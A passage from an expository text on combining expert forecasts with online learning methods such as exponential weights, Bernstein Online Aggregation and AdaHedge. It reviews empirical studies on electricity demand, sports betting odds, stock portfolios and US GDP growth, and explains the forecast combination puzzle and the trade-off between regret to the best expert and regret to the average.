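The best fixed mixture was the hardest of the three benchmarks to beat in both countries. The figures for single experts cover only the rounds in which they were active, so they are harder to compare. The French experts were more active in difficult periods, which partly explains why the best of them looks worse than the simple average.

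The learning rate prescribed by the general bound for convex losses performed poorly. In Slovakia it was about 8 × 10⁻⁸, because the bound allows for errors as large as the highest demand, B = 1,020 megawatts. The best rate in hindsight was 4 × 10⁻⁶, 50 times higher. Even the rate for squared loss, 1/(2B²), would have been only 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. In France, the prescribed rate was about 10⁻⁶ and gave the same error as the simple average. A rate of 0.02 gave an error of 0.784, close to that of the best single expert.

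Devaine and colleagues therefore tuned the rate on the data, using in each round the rate that would have produced the smallest total loss so far. This is follow the leader applied to learning rates, and they have no regret guarantee for it. Abélès, de Vilmarest and Wintemberger also forecast French demand in *Adaptive Time Series Forecasting with Markovian Variance Switching* (2024), and likewise suggest a grid search for the rate with the lowest total loss.

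Even with tuning, ordinary exponential weights did no better than the simple average in France. Starting weights made a larger difference. When every French model started with equal weight, the family with 15 variants had 15 times the weight of the single model that looks for similar days. Giving each of the three families a third of the starting weight instead reduced the error with online tuning from 0.724 to 0.696.

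The gradient version replaces each squared loss with its linear approximation at the combined forecast, as Bernstein Online Aggregation does, so the weights move towards a good mixture instead of the best single expert. Its regret against the best fixed mixture is at most of order √(T ln N). In both countries it had a lower error than that mixture, which is possible because its weights can change over time.

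On the French data, adding fixed share to the gradient version gave the lowest error with online tuning, 0.623. The gradient methods also made fewer large errors on these data than the best expert or the best fixed mixture, which matters to a company that risks penalties or blackouts.

### Football and tennis matches

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the aggregating algorithm on bookmakers' odds, using the learning rate from their theorem. The football data cover 6,473 English league matches over three seasons, with eight bookmakers as experts. The tennis data cover 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with four bookmakers.

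Odds have to be converted into probabilities first. If a bookmaker pays 1.8, 3.5 and 4.5 times the stake for a home win, a draw and an away win, the inverses are 0.556, 0.286 and 0.222. They add up to 1.063 rather than 1 because the bookmaker builds in a profit margin. Dividing each inverse by this sum gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.27 and 0.21.

For each data set, the table shows the largest regret at any point, measured in Brier loss relative to the best bookmaker up to that point.

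| Method | Football | Bound | Tennis | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm, η = 1 | 1.16 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Weighted average, prescribed η | 1.66 | 11.09 | 2.45 | 5.55 |
| Weighted average, η = 1 | 1.13 | none | 1.11 | none |
| One bookmaker at random, best η in hindsight | 2.37 | none | 1.42 | none |
| Follow the leader | 2.80 | none | 1.56 | none |
| Simple average | 2.54 | none | 3.79 | none |

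The aggregating algorithm's regret reached 56% of its bound for football and 87% for tennis, so the bounds gave a fairly good idea of its actual regret. The weighted average's bounds were much looser, and its prescribed learning rates, 3/16 for football and 1/4 for tennis, were too low. At η = 1 it had slightly lower regret than the aggregating algorithm, although the constant bound does not cover it at that rate.

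The differences in accuracy are tiny. Averaged over all the tennis matches, the simple average's largest regret is less than 0.0004 per match. The bookmakers' forecasts were probably too similar for the choice of method to matter much. Vovk and Zhdanov did not report the best fixed mixture, but the best bookmaker was a harder benchmark than the simple average, at least at the points of largest regret.

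Several matches often took place at the same time, so some outcomes were not yet known when the next forecast was due. Updating the weights only after simultaneous matches had ended produced plots that looked exactly the same.

### Stock portfolios

Remlinger, Alasseur and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting*, combined investment strategies instead of forecasts. They trained 13 models, from linear regressions to neural networks, to predict next month's returns on US stocks. Each model's strategy bought the 10% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the 10% with the lowest. Bernstein Online Aggregation then weighted the 13 strategies over 360 monthly rounds, from 1987 to 2016. The algorithm sets its own learning rate from past losses, as its theory prescribes.

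The study reports no squared errors for the combination. Its main measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return divided by its volatility.

| Portfolio | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Worst monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein Online Aggregation | 49% | 2.77 | 8% |
| Best single expert | 50% | 2.74 | 16% |
| Simple average | 36% | 2.56 | 18% |
| Best mixture of the previous year | 43% | 2.60 | 16% |
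| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 50% | 2.92 | 7% |

The best fixed mixture was again the hardest benchmark. The aggregation barely beat the best expert on the Sharpe ratio, but its worst month was much less severe. Two of the 13 strategies held 67% of the weight on average, so the aggregation came close to following the leaders. The study also reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.82 for a larger pool with 20 additional variants of these two models. The simple average of that pool reached 2.79.

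On the 1,000 smallest stocks, the simple average had the highest Sharpe ratio, 3.07, against 2.59 for the aggregation and 2.57 for the best expert. The loss function helps explain this, because it measures how far a strategy's return is from that of the best possible portfolio, the tenth of stocks that turned out to perform best. Strategies almost always fall short of that target, so the loss mainly rewards high returns. The aggregation earned more than the simple average, 97% a year against 73%, but its volatility was also higher, 37% against 24%. The regret bound applies to the squared loss and gives no guarantee for the Sharpe ratio.

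### US economic growth

Ballarin and colleagues forecast the growth of US gross domestic product one quarter ahead, over 48 quarters. Their experts are echo state networks, which are neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only the final layer needs fitting. The inputs are 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series. Each pool of experts contains 1,000 networks, and the study covers four network designs and four ways of varying the networks within a pool.

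The next table shows the design with the lowest error. Each figure is the mean squared error divided by that of a constant forecast equal to the average growth rate in the data used to fit the models.

| Forecast | Networks differ only in random connections | Networks also differ in two settings |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Single network from an earlier study | 0.682 | 0.682 |
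| Simple average | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Inverse mean squared error | 0.727 | 0.802 |
| Exponential weights, fixed rate | 0.688 | 0.630 |
| Exponential weights, decreasing rate | 0.686 | 0.603 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| Follow the leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |

Follow the leader, not exponential weights, achieved the reported reduction of up to 54%, which corresponds to the 0.465 in the last row and is relative to the constant forecast. The reduction is 39% relative to the autoregressive model, which predicts growth from its value in the previous quarter, and 44% relative to the simple average of the same networks.

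The figure is also the best of 16 combinations of network design and pool. Across the 16, follow the leader reduced the error by 9% to 54% relative to the constant forecast, and AdaHedge by 29% to 52%. Follow the leader did worse than the simple average in two combinations, while AdaHedge and the other two versions of exponential weights beat the simple average in all 16.

The best single network appears to have been the hardest benchmark to beat. In the more varied pools, some networks reduced the error by up to 60%. The study does not report the best fixed mixture.

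The fixed and decreasing rates follow the square-root formulas for losses between 0 and 1, but the squared errors in the main results were not scaled to that range. AdaHedge avoids this problem because it adapts to the size of the losses. When Ballarin and colleagues clipped and rescaled the losses to lie between 0 and 1, AdaHedge and follow the leader performed similarly.

The constant regret bound is of little use for this experiment, which had only 48 rounds. With 1,000 experts, always forecasting the middle of the range has a better guarantee for up to 55 rounds.

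### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have long found that a simple average of forecasts often does better than a combination with estimated weights. Stock and Watson called this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

One explanation is estimation error. Suppose two experts have errors that average zero, and the forecaster gives the first a weight of w and the second the rest. The mean squared error of the combination is

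M + (w − w*)² × V,

where w* is the best weight, M is the mean squared error at that weight, and V is the variance of the difference between the experts' errors. The simple average adds (1/2 − w*)² × V to M. Estimating w* by least squares from n independent observations adds about M/n.

If the experts' errors have variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the first expert is 0.72 and M is 0.966. The simple average has a mean squared error of 0.988, which is 0.022 higher. The estimated weight beats the simple average only after about 43 observations, or nearly 11 years of quarterly data. With N experts, the forecaster has to estimate N − 1 weights, and the added error is about (N − 1) × M/n when n is much larger than N.

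*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier research showing that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that this is why the simple average can outperform a combination with estimated weights when the best weights are nearly equal.

The other explanation is that when experts are similar, the best weights improve little on equal weights. If all experts have the same error variance and every pair has the same error correlation, equal weights are the best. *Forecast combinations* reports that Elliott (2011) calculated the largest possible gain from using the best weights and found it often too small to offset the error in estimating them. According to Ballarin and colleagues, Elliott and Liao (2026) find that, under restrictions on the errors that they draw from real data, the possible gain can be small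 even if the forecaster knows the best weights. Elliott and Liao's analysis assumes unbiased forecasts, which machine learning models do not necessarily provide.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) tested combinations with estimated weights against combinations with fixed weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The results suggest that the puzzle persists even when the fixed weight is far from the best one, so nearly equal best weights don't fully explain it.

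### When unequal weights help

Exponential weights avoid part of the estimation problem because they use only each expert's total loss and do not estimate correlations between the experts' errors. They start as a simple average, but at any fixed learning rate they eventually concentrate on the best single expert, which may be less accurate than the simple average.

For the two unbiased experts described earlier, with uncorrelated errors of variance 1 and 2, the simple average has a mean squared error of 0.75, against 1 for the better expert. Without correlation, the better expert beats the simple average only if the other's error variance is more than three times its own. With a correlation of 0.8, a variance ratio of 1.23 is enough, because averaging then cancels less of the error.

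Exponential weights should therefore help most when some experts are clearly worse than others, and the results on economic growth support this. In the more varied pools, about a fifth of the networks had such a strong penalty on large coefficients that their forecasts were close to zero. For the design in the table, the greater variety raised the simple average's error from 0.730 to 0.832 but lowered AdaHedge's from 0.590 to 0.484. This is consistent with Elliott and Liao's conclusion that the best weights, when they produce large gains, mostly do so by discarding some forecasts and averaging the rest. Exponential weights with a moderate learning rate can have the same effect for a time, because poor experts lose their weight long before the weights of good experts with similar losses move apart.

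### Regret to the best expert and regret to the average

A forecaster might want a guarantee relative to the best expert and protection against doing worse than the average. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues show in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* that these aims conflict. They measure performance by the mean loss and compare it with the average of all the experts' total losses.

The two sequences used earlier to study the learning rate illustrate the conflict. For small η, exponential weights has a regret of about (ln 2)/η when one expert is always right, and about ηT/8 when the two experts take turns being right. In the second case both experts finish with the same total loss, so the regret to the average is also about ηT/8. The product of the two regrets is about 0.087T for any small η, so changing η to lower one raises the other.

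Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the product of the worst-case regrets is at least of order T for every method whose weights on two experts depend only on the difference between their totals. Suppose such a method takes r rounds to raise the weight of a perfect expert from at most 1/2 to 2/3. Over those rounds it loses at least r/3 more than that expert, and in some round the weight rises by at least 1/(6r). An adversary can then alternate which expert does better, so that the weights move back and forth across this step. The forecaster loses an extra 1/(6r) every two rounds, or about T/(12r) in total, while the two experts finish with equal totals.

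Their algorithm Phased Aggression avoids this limit by at first spreading most of the weight equally across the experts. It mixes equal weights with the weights of an ordinary algorithm whose regret to the best expert is at most R. The ordinary algorithm's share is 1/R in the first phase and doubles in each new phase. A phase ends when the best expert has gained 2R more than the average during that phase.

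In the first phase the forecaster can fall behind the average by at most R × 1/R = 1. If the phase ends, the ordinary algorithm is at least R ahead of the average, so the forecaster is at least 1 ahead. It can lose at most 2 in the second phase, at most 4 in the third, and so on. The gains from completed phases offset all but 1 of the possible loss in the current phase, so the regret to the average never exceeds 1. The regret to the best expert rises from R to order R log R.

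Under squared loss, a forecaster who announces averages can more simply add the simple average to the pool as an extra expert. Suppose it gets half the starting weight and ten other experts share the rest equally. For data between 0 and 1 and η = 1/2, the regret is then at most 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4 against the simple average and 2 ln 20 ≈ 6.0 against the best of the ten, up from 4.6 without the extra expert. Even-Dar and colleagues note that this does not remove the conflict for the mean loss, but it works for squared loss because the extra expert also benefits from averaging. In the example with error variances of 1 and 2, the simple average would eventually take nearly all the weight, and the mean squared error would approach 0.75 instead of 1.
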